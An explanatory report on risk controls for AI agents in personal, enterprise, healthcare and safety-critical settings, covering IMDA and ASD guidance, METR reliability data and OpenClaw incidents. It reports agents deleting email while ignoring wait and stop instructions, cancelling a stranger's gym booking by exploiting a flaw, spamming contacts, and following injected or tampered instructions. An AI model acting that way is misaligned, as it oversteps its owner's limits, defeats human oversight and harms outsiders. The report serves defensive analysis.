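# Risk controls for autonomous AI agents in personal, enterprise, healthcare and safety-critical use

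## What an AI agent can do, and why the setting changes the risk

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out several steps towards a goal, through tools that change things outside the model. While a chatbot can tell a user how to move a meeting, an agent can open the calendar, move the meeting and write to the attendees. Programmers use agents to write and test code, companies use them to answer customers, and private users connect them to their email and files. Agents have also begun to work in medicine and critical infrastructure, where a mistake can injure somebody.

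Controls (measures that make a harmful action less likely or less damaging) are used on AI agents in personal, enterprise, healthcare and safety-critical settings. They are often the same controls: a line in the instructions, a missing permission, or a button that a person must press. But a missed cancer treatment is far worse than a misfiled email, and it is far from clear that controls adequate for an email assistant are adequate where errors injure people or the law demands proof. That depends on what the agent can do, how often it fails, and who bears the consequences.

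### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent, starting with the model. This is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. Memory holds what the agent should keep from earlier exchanges or look up in documents. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a calendar, a database or a payment service. Permissions determine what each tool may do, such as whether the agent may only read the calendar or also change it.

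Suppose a customer tells an appointment-booking agent that Thursday no longer suits her. The surrounding software passes her message to the model, together with the agent's instructions and any relevant memory. The model produces a request to look up free slots, and the software runs it and returns the result as text. The model then produces a request to move the booking, and the exchange continues until it produces a closing message instead of a request. Because ordinary software carries out the requests and the model never changes the calendar directly, a limit that does not depend on the model can be placed between the two.

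The model receives both the owner's instructions and the customer's message as text and may not distinguish between them. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in an email or on a web page, which can sometimes get the agent to treat it as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

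### Action space and autonomy

Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in their action space and in their autonomy. An agent's action space is everything it can do, as determined by its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy is how far it decides what to do next without a person's approval. Autonomy depends on how detailed the instructions are (a fixed procedure leaves far less to decide than "use your judgement") and on how closely people are involved.

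IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent. With a small action space and high autonomy, the agent can search and read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault, but it cannot write to files or access outside systems. With a large action space and low autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or a fixed procedure dictates it. With both a large action space and high autonomy, it writes code, tests it and releases it to users by itself.

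For human involvement the authority uses four levels, which it takes from work at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database, and the person can take over or pause the work at any time.
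- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as the deletion of a database or a payment above a set amount.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The distinction between action space and autonomy helps when deciding how to make an agent safer. Removing a tool shrinks the action space. Adding an approval step lowers autonomy but leaves the tool in place, so safety then depends on the approver's attention. The distinction also shows why computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, call for particular caution. Their one tool lets them do nearly anything a person at that computer could do, so there may be no separate tool to remove.

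### Likelihood times severity

Risk here means the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity. If the booking agent handles 200 bookings a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes two mistakes a day, whether it works for a hairdresser or a cancer clinic. The hairdresser has two annoyed customers and can fix each mistake with a phone call, but at the clinic two patients may miss treatment.

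Multiplying frequency by severity can give the same result for a trivial nuisance every day and a death every ten years, but hardly anybody treats them alike. Somebody therefore has to decide on a risk tolerance, the frequency and severity of harm that the responsible party, or the law, accepts. IMDA lists a domain's tolerance of error among the factors that affect severity, and contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. The contrast is sound, but tolerance is also the standard for judging whether the resulting risk is acceptable. An error rate that is tolerable in meeting summaries may rule out a payment agent altogether, whatever the other factors are.

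Access to sensitive data mostly raises the severity of harm. An agent that has never had access to customer records cannot leak them. Persistent memory increases the danger because the agent can carry a confidential detail from a session where it is needed into one where it isn't. Valuable data probably raises the likelihood of harm too, because it gives attackers a motive.

Reversibility, meaning whether an action can be undone and how much effort or money that takes, affects only the severity of an error. An agent that puts a meeting on the wrong day can move it back. An email to somebody outside the company cannot be taken back, and a contract or a sale creates obligations that remain after the record is corrected. People can also only undo an error they have noticed. A wrong entry in a patient's file can be corrected in the software, but the correction does not undo what a nurse has already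 done because of it.

Exposure to outsiders raises both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and the authority lists it under both. Harm is more likely when an agent reads incoming mail or the open web, where anyone can plant hostile text, than when it reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff. It can also be more severe, because an agent with a channel to the outside can send private data through it or overwhelm someone else's system with requests. The factors also compound. An agent that holds private data, reads messages from strangers and can send its own messages has all the capabilities an attacker needs to steal that data.

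The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work in the logs. The tool was low-risk by itself, but the agent's permissions turned a small breach into a large one. This is the argument for least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its present task needs. The agencies' everyday examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

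### Limits in words and limits in software

A prompt-level control is a limit given to the model as an instruction, such as "never cancel an appointment without asking me." The model can lose track of the instruction, misinterpret it, or be manipulated into ignoring it. Software or hardware outside the model enforces a system-level control. If the owner withholds the permission to cancel appointments, for example, injected text cannot give the agent that permission.

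Human approval can belong to either kind. An instruction to ask before acting relies on the model to follow it, whereas calendar software can hold every cancellation until a person clicks, whatever the model does. IMDA recommends the enforced version where possible because prompt-level limits may be bypassed or "forgotten", and it generally prefers fixed rules in software for higher-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that no fixed rule captures well. For example, harmful content takes too many forms for a list of forbidden words, so a second model that screens the text may work best.

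System-level controls have limits. Whoever configures them can grant too much access, or check a permission only at start-up, so that the agent keeps it after the reason for it has gone. A more serious limit is that a permission covers a type of action, regardless of whether the particular action is right. The clinic's agent needs permission to move appointments to do its job, and the same permission lets it move the wrong patient's appointment. A payment cap that stops a €50,000 mistake still allows €50 mistakes. Least privilege therefore helps most with agents whose dangerous actions lie outside their job. Where the job itself is the dangerous action, as with a prescription or a steering command, a developer can still add checks on the content of each request, but much of the safety has to come from the agent being correct, or from something that catches its errors.

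### Four settings

How correct an agent must be depends on who could get hurt when it makes a mistake and who has a say in that risk, and both vary by setting.

| Setting | Who is harmed | Who accepts the risk | Who can demand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The owner, and people whose messages the agent handles | The owner, often by leaving the default settings alone | Hardly anyone beforehand; courts and consumer authorities afterwards |
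| Enterprise, including finance | The company, its customers and its staff | Management, within the law | Business customers and auditors; in finance, supervisors as well |
| Healthcare | Patients | Clinicians and institutions, within limits that regulators set; patients in part | Medical regulators, professional boards, courts |
| Safety-critical (vehicles, aircraft, industrial plant) | Passengers, workers, bystanders | Operators, within limits that public authorities set for people who never agreed to anything | Safety authorities, often before operation starts |

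Loose controls are tolerable in personal use largely because the person who accepts the risk is often the one who would be harmed. An owner who gives an agent full access to a private inbox is mostly risking their own property, whereas a pedestrian has not chosen the risk posed by a driverless car. As more of the risk falls on people who did not choose it, evidence that a third party can check has to replace user satisfaction as the justification for taking it.

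An agent's risks depend on the data it can reach and the actions it can take, whatever use it was sold for. A personal assistant on a work laptop can read company files, and a private inbox may hold test results and letters from a doctor. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps, on any main work or personal device that contains sensitive data.

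Official advice differs on how widely organisations should use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out most of healthcare and nearly all safety-critical use, although the same agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. IMDA lets an organisation go ahead if it judges the risk that remains after its controls to be tolerable. Some of the difference arises because the Directorate and its partners are security services that write with attackers in mind. The rest is a disagreement about whether anyone can yet estimate the remaining risk well enough to accept it.

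### How reliable is a capable agent?

The best-known measurements of what agents can do come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works unsupervised. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

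Half the time is no standard for a clinic, or for a hairdresser. To get from 50% to something more useful one needs an assumption about how failures arrive, and the simplest comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*: a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work that the task contains. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/T50), and a task twice as long has the square of the original chance. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the expression equal to a required reliability r and solving for t gives

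T(r) = T50 × log2(1/r).

In February 2026, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. For a 12-hour horizon, the formula gives task lengths of 3.9 hours at 80% reliability, 10 minutes at 99%, and one minute at 99.9%.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, so the first step of that descent can be tested.

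| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by the formula | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 6 h 34 min | 2 h 7 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

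The formula overestimates the 80% horizon for all of these models. Claude Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon is less than a third of what a constant failure rate implies. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% figure is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, but a higher value would widen the gap between the predicted and measured 80% horizons.

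Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he says an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the chance of failure is highest early in a task and falls as the agent gets further. Hamilton's curve (a Weibull distribution) adds a parameter k, which is 1 for a constant failure rate and less than 1 for a falling one. The models' k values cluster around 0.6. The formula becomes T50 × (log2(1/r))^(1/k), and with k = 0.6 a 12-hour horizon shrinks to about 1 hour 50 minutes at 80% reliability and to under 40 seconds at 99%, compared with 10 minutes at 99% under a constant rate.

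Nobody should lean on the 40 seconds either. Hamilton found that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than his, and by Ord's account the two differ by a factor of twenty over the 99% horizon. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them at all, since it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. (People are no model of steadiness here: their k is about 0.37, so that with the same 50% horizon they would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.)

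Rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish helps with the reliability problem. METR extended its tasks in November 2026, with an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On the constant-rate formula, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks an agent can handle by a factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 doublings to recover. At the current pace, that is about a year for each nine, or about twenty months with k = 0.6. Those are short waits by the standards of medicine or aviation, if the trend holds and carries over to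 the work in question.

METR's time horizons may not carry over to other work, because they are measured mostly on self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks where a computer can check success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, though the data were less robust. Some of the tasks METR added in November call for judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot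 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal figures that the 80% horizon on real work there is far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that it grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected.

Average success rates also hide large differences between tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A clinic's agent could be far more reliable than any formula implies, or could never work, depending on which of these tasks the clinic's bookings resemble. The clinic would have to test the agent on bookings to find out.

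Even a perfect measure of task success would not measure harm. Many failures are harmless because the agent gives up or produces code that does not run, and a person does the job instead. An agent can also cause harm by completing its task. In another of the scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which would count as a success on a benchmark that checked whether it had followed its instructions.

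## Personal use: an OpenClaw agent deletes its owner's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, which of her emails it would delete. As a precaution, she told it to wait for her approval, but it started deleting emails without it. The agent was running on a Mac mini while she gave it orders from her phone. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on keeping AI systems within their instructions.

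She first tried the agent on a small test inbox. It sorted the messages well for weeks, and she came to trust it with small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Then she connected her real inbox. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to."

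Yue blames compaction for the failure. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and every email the agent reads uses some of that space. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding software replaces older text with a shorter version. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she says the instruction to wait was lost in the process. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that the product's documentation doesn't independently confirm her explanation. The agent's commands are at least consistent with it. One included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, so the sorting task had survived even though the instruction to wait had not.

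At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. Some may have been recoverable, since mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

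### Why three of the four controls failed

Yue's trial run tested whether the agent could tell junk from useful mail, but not whether it would retain the instruction after compaction, because the small inbox apparently never triggered compaction. More weeks of the same trial would not have tested this either. A short trial is weak evidence even about failures that can occur with a small inbox. After 20 consecutive runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% per run, at 95% confidence.

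The instruction to wait was a prompt-level control, and it shared the context window with the emails. It was therefore most likely to be lost on a big job, when the agent could do the most damage. Yue could have put the instruction in one of the files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, but it would still have worked only if the model obeyed it.

Her stop messages had the same weakness. They reached the agent as chat, so they could work only if the software passed them on promptly and the model acted on them. The screenshots don't show which of these steps failed. A dependable remote stop would end the agent's process, or cut off its access to the mailbox, without involving the model.

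Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following instructions. But it came late, and Yue had to be close enough to run to the computer. If she had been farther away, the agent could have kept deleting until no old mail was left.

Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the incident. Yue had so far asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made without permission to delete email, so applying least privilege would have caused her little inconvenience.

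### What OpenClaw allows by default

OpenClaw also has a system-level approval step that could have helped. The labels in Yue's screenshots show that the agent worked by running commands on the Mac mini, and software outside the model can hold such commands until the owner approves them. OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* explains how. According to the page's May 2026 version, however, commands ran without approval unless the owner tightened the settings, a default the developers named "YOLO mode".

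By June OpenClaw offered five modes for commands on the owner's machine:

- "Deny" blocks them all.
- "Allowlist" runs only commands that the owner has listed in advance.
- "Ask" runs the listed commands and asks the owner about the rest.
- "Auto" sends unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before it turns to a person.
- "Full" runs everything without asking.

The June page does not state which mode a new owner starts with, but it tells anyone who wants a more conservative setup to tighten the policy. The approval mechanism is fairly thorough when switched on. The software records the exact command the owner approved and rejects the run if the command has changed since. If it needs approval and can't reach anybody, it refuses the command by default. These checks don't protect an owner who has left approvals off.

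Setting up the approval step also takes some skill. Suppose Yue had put her mail program on the list so that the agent could search without asking. If the same program also deletes mail, the agent could delete without asking too. An owner can add a pattern that permits the program only with certain arguments, such as those for a search, but few private users will write one. The developers describe approvals as a way to reduce accidents. Once the owner approves a command, it can change any file that its permissions cover.

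Commercial agents can have different limits. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, its general-purpose agent, in February 2026, the tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open. Willison saw this as a shortcoming and hoped for a cloud version. That would be more convenient, but the owner couldn't stop the agent by running to a Mac mini, so the company would have to provide a working stop control.

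### How often safeguards fail in tests

Yue's experience is one case, and it involved no attacker. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how often an OpenClaw agent does something harmful without asking, with and without an attacker's interference. They ran a live copy on a Mac mini, connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's files, using accounts they controlled. Six of their 12 scenarios were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan or medical notes, and the rest were actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds or permanently deleting email.

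The team tested each scenario on four models, five times per case. A run counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation, so a refusal or a clarifying question counted as safe. The team then repeated the scenarios after tampering with the agent's memory, its profile and rules, or its skills (add-ons that give it new abilities), all of which persist between sessions. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in harm.

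| Tampering with | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Memory | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Profile and rules | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Skills | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 |

The first row is the most worrying for an ordinary owner, because nobody had interfered with the agent. The four models average 24.6% in that row. Security researchers wrote the scenarios to be dangerous, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in daily use, but it does mean that an owner can't count on the agent to pause before a dangerous action.

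Wang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in the architecture and not in any particular model, but their results only partly support this. Opus 4.6 did much better than Sonnet 4.5 in every row, so the choice of model matters a good deal. The argument is strongest for skills that contain executable scripts, which the computer runs without the model necessarily reading them. Harmful text in a skill's description succeeded against Opus 4.6 in only 3.3% of runs, but harmful scripts succeeded every time. Newer models than these four may resist harmful text better still, but that won't stop scripts they don't read.

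The team also tried three defences, all on Sonnet 4.5, the model that did worst under tampering.

| Defence | No tampering | Memory | Profile and rules | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts added to memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Written safety rules | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| Checklist before each action | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The written rules included "confirm before acting on external systems", which is nearly what Yue told her agent. In runs without tampering, the rules cut the number of harmful runs from 16 in 60 to 8 in 60. Some of that improvement could be luck, since there were only 12 scenarios, and 8 in 60 is still a lot when the agent had been given the rules. The checklist, which made the agent answer questions about the user's intent and the action's reversibility before acting, cut harmful runs to 1 in 60. However,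 it helped little unless the agent loaded it at the start of the session.

Another safeguard was an instruction to the agent to be wary of changing its memory and profile and to wait for the owner's approval first. The share of attempts that led to harmful changes fell from 87% to 5%. Legitimate changes, such as noting a contact's details, also fell by 93%, so the agent almost stopped learning. A real owner could approve the good changes, but would have to answer a question about every change and spot the bad ones without help.

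All of these defences rely on text that the model reads, so the experiment shows how well prompt-level controls work on this agent but does not test system-level ones. The researchers think that protection against harmful skills needs measures such as running the agent in an isolated environment or checking where code comes from.

Reports from users are consistent with this. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and the security-tagged issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository, where its developers track faults. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern. Using a standard catalogue, they identified 521 instances of 59 types of software weakness. Access problems, such as missing login checks and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of the instances.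 Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4% and injection, including prompt injection, for 16.7%.

These are counts of what people reported, and the researchers did not check whether anyone could exploit each weakness. The counts also don't give a failure rate per user. They are more useful for showing what goes wrong outside a laboratory. One user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages he hadn't authorised. While another user slept, an agent stuck in a loop used about two million tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

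Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggestions from commenters on how to run the agent more safely. The largest group, 27%, concerned limiting access, while 17% concerned isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and 10% concerned human oversight, including confirmation before changes. These priorities fit Yue's case well, although their popularity doesn't prove that the measures work.

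### A stranger loses a place in the queue

Yue's agent harmed mainly Yue, but a case from an Australian gym suggests that personal agents can also put other people's interests at risk. This makes it hard to maintain the common argument for light controls on personal agents, that owners risk only what is theirs.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relayed an ABC News report that an agent had booked gym classes beyond the permitted period, removed another customer from a waiting list and been unable to reverse the removal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the events to April and identifies the user as Andrew Bird and the agent as OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6.

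Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent whether he could move up. It found that the booking system didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the other member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. Nothing suggests that anyone told them what had happened.

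The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the agent could cancel other members' places, but not that it had done so. The claim that somebody lost a place comes from later press reports and the messages they quote, and ASD mentions no investigation of its own.

Other cases involved harm to outsiders but no flaw in third-party software. After the engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his text messages, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh's character appeared under an AI agent's name after he rejected the agent's code for a software project he helps maintain.

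The claim that owners risk only their own property is true of an agent that sorts private files, but not of one that can write to anything other people use or read, including email, chat and nearly every booking system. Bird lost nothing and gained a place, so he had less reason than the stranger to prevent the error.

Bird's case also shows a limit of least privilege. He could hardly have withheld permission to cancel other people's bookings, since no member was supposed to have it. The gym's website showed members some limits that the underlying system did not enforce. That was good enough for people using the website, but the agent dealt with the underlying system directly. Only the gym's supplier could fix this gap, so ASD tells online services to authenticate their users properly and to expect agents to find such gaps.

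The agency advises individuals, as it does organisations, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also tells them to have a person review the agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. Limiting the agent to low-risk tasks would not have helped here, because almost anyone would class booking a gym session as low-risk. Having a person review its actions might have helped, if Bird had understood that the request on his screen would cancel somebody else's place.

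The law also puts little pressure on owners. According to IBTimes UK, the three Australian offences that cover such conduct all require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. The outlet found no report of charges. The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a deployer.

### The case for light control

There is still a good case for leaving personal users largely alone. They choose the tool, and many of their losses are small. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. Other people can also learn from private experiments without repeating them, since Yue and Bird both published what went wrong. Controls also take away some of what people want from an agent. An assistant that asks before every step saves little work, and one that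 may not update its memory can't learn its owner's habits.

Bird argues from experience that agents become valuable when they have fairly generous permissions. After the gym incident, he still thought the permissions were worth granting. He asks only that people be honest about the trade-off.

The strangers in these cases never consented, though, and even an owner's consent carries less weight when the owner can't foresee the failure. Yue knew far more about AI than most owners do, and her trial still misled her. Someone who installs an agent and keeps the default settings has hardly considered the risk, which is why the defaults matter so much.

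The trade-off is also less severe than Bird suggests, because the agent needs broad permissions only for actions the owner wants it to take alone. Akhond and colleagues quote a Reddit user who recommends giving a programming agent a GitHub credential that can only propose changes, so that a person decides which ones to accept.

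## Company use: Singapore's framework and a support desk that sorts tasks by risk

A company can control an agent in ways that few private owners manage, such as giving it its own account, paying an engineer to check its work and stopping staff from loosening the settings. A company also has more to lose, because the agent may reach customers' records or the systems that run the business. IMDA wrote its framework for such companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January launch notice, presents it as guidance. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

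The framework has four parts. A company should assess and limit the risks before it deploys an agent, make people accountable for what the agent does, build and test technical controls, and prepare the people who will use it. IMDA applies all four to OpenClaw, which companies such as Grab and Microsoft have tried out. The framework includes only a one-page summary of this exercise, and the details are in IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), subtitled *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*. Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) pointed users to the case study in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

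### OpenClaw at work

IMDA's main advice on risk is to keep OpenClaw, in its default form, out of mission-critical environments, which for a company means core production systems, systems that must not go down and anything that handles sensitive data. OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and by late April 2026 the vulnerability database OpenCVE listed more than 400 flaws in it. More than ten were critical, which can let a stranger take over the whole system remotely. The developers have fixed many of the flaws, and a popular open-source program attracts more people who look for them, so the count doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than its rivals. The agent's default access is a more lasting problem. Unless someone restricts it, the agent can open any file that the employee who installed it can open, and in a shared Slack channel it may follow instructions from anyone there.

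For the uses that remain, IMDA prefers several agents with narrow jobs, such as one for calendars and one for code, to a single agent with access to everything. An attacker who takes over the calendar agent then can't touch the code. But IMDA also lists interacting agents as a source of risk, because their mistakes can compound. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the agents apart, since two narrow agents that share a memory and exchange messages are close to being one broad agent.

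People remain responsible for what an agent does. Managers decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security staff try to break it, and users report faults. IMDA wants a person to approve financial transactions, code that runs in production, messages sent outside the company in its name, and the deletion of critical data, with software enforcing the approval where possible. It also suggests tracking how often approvers reject requests and how fast they answer, because someone who accepts everything within seconds probably isn't checking the requests.

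Most of the case study concerns technical controls. Each agent should have its own accounts and credentials, which no person uses. The company can then tell the agent's actions in the logs from those of the employee it works for, and can cut the agent off without locking anyone out. IMDA would also keep real passwords away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate service replaces it with the real credential from a vault as the request goes out. If injected text gets the model to reveal its password, the attacker gets only the placeholder. The off switch, the rules on outgoing traffic and the logging belong in a layer that the agent can't change.

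Before deployment, the company should try to make the agent do what it mustn't. A tester asks it to open a file outside its permissions and checks that the software refuses, since another setting can stop a restriction such as a network rule from working. The tester also asks it to "clean up the folder" and checks that it shows a preview and waits for approval. IMDA wants the approval step tested in long jobs with many steps too, because Summer Yue's email agent lost its instruction to wait during such a job. In a trial by Google and Singapore's government, a computer-use agent working on applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases, IMDA reports.

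While the agent is running, the logs should show which agent took each action. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer empties on restart, so a company that restarts a misbehaving agent may destroy the evidence. Restarting may not fix the agent either, because instructions planted in its memory survive. IMDA describes an attacker who plants an instruction to gather financial data in one place, and later another to copy any gathered data to an outside backup. Each instruction looks harmless alone. The remedy is to rebuild a compromised agent from a clean copy and check its stored memory.

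IMDA says staff should know what the agent can access, how it tends to fail and whom to call, and should keep enough of their skills to do the work when the agent is down.

IMDA separates personal experiments, internal company use and customer-facing use, and wants stronger safeguards where the risk is higher, though it sets no numerical thresholds. Stability Solutions, one of the companies that contributed to the framework, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible, but the agent that answers outsiders gets only a curated set of data, and employees vet messages before they reach it. The framework's advice is sensible, and much of it concerns system-level controls, but it rests on the experience of the firms and agencies that contributed. IMDA offers no figures to show that companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

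### A support desk with three tiers

The framework's clearest example of matching autonomy to risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software. Dayos replaced its own ServiceNow system, a common product for handling IT requests, with an agent built on its Hero platform. The agent reads each ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

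| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied | A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix | An engineer approves the fix before it runs |
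| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing | People do the work |

The scheme saves the engineers' attention for the tickets that need it. (Under the stricter advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, to use agents only for low-risk tasks, little beyond Tier 1 would remain.)

Tier 1 deserves the most scrutiny because no engineer sees the action before it happens. Reversing an action doesn't always undo its damage, although Dayos argues that errors in this tier can do no lasting harm because every action is reversible. For example, if an impostor gets an employee's password reset, the company can reset it again, but it can't take back what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. The audit may come two weeks later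 and covers only some of the actions. If 1% of the actions were wrong and the reviewer checked 50 of them, the chance of catching at least one error would be about 40%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 300.

Dayos publishes no point scale, but its three questions are easy enough to apply to tasks it doesn't mention.

| New task | Severity of a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person review it? | Tier |
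|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a laptop to the office printer | Low | Yes | Yes, but it's hardly worth the time | 1 |
| Permanently delete a former employee's mailbox | High, if the company later needs the mail in a dispute | No | Yes | 3 |
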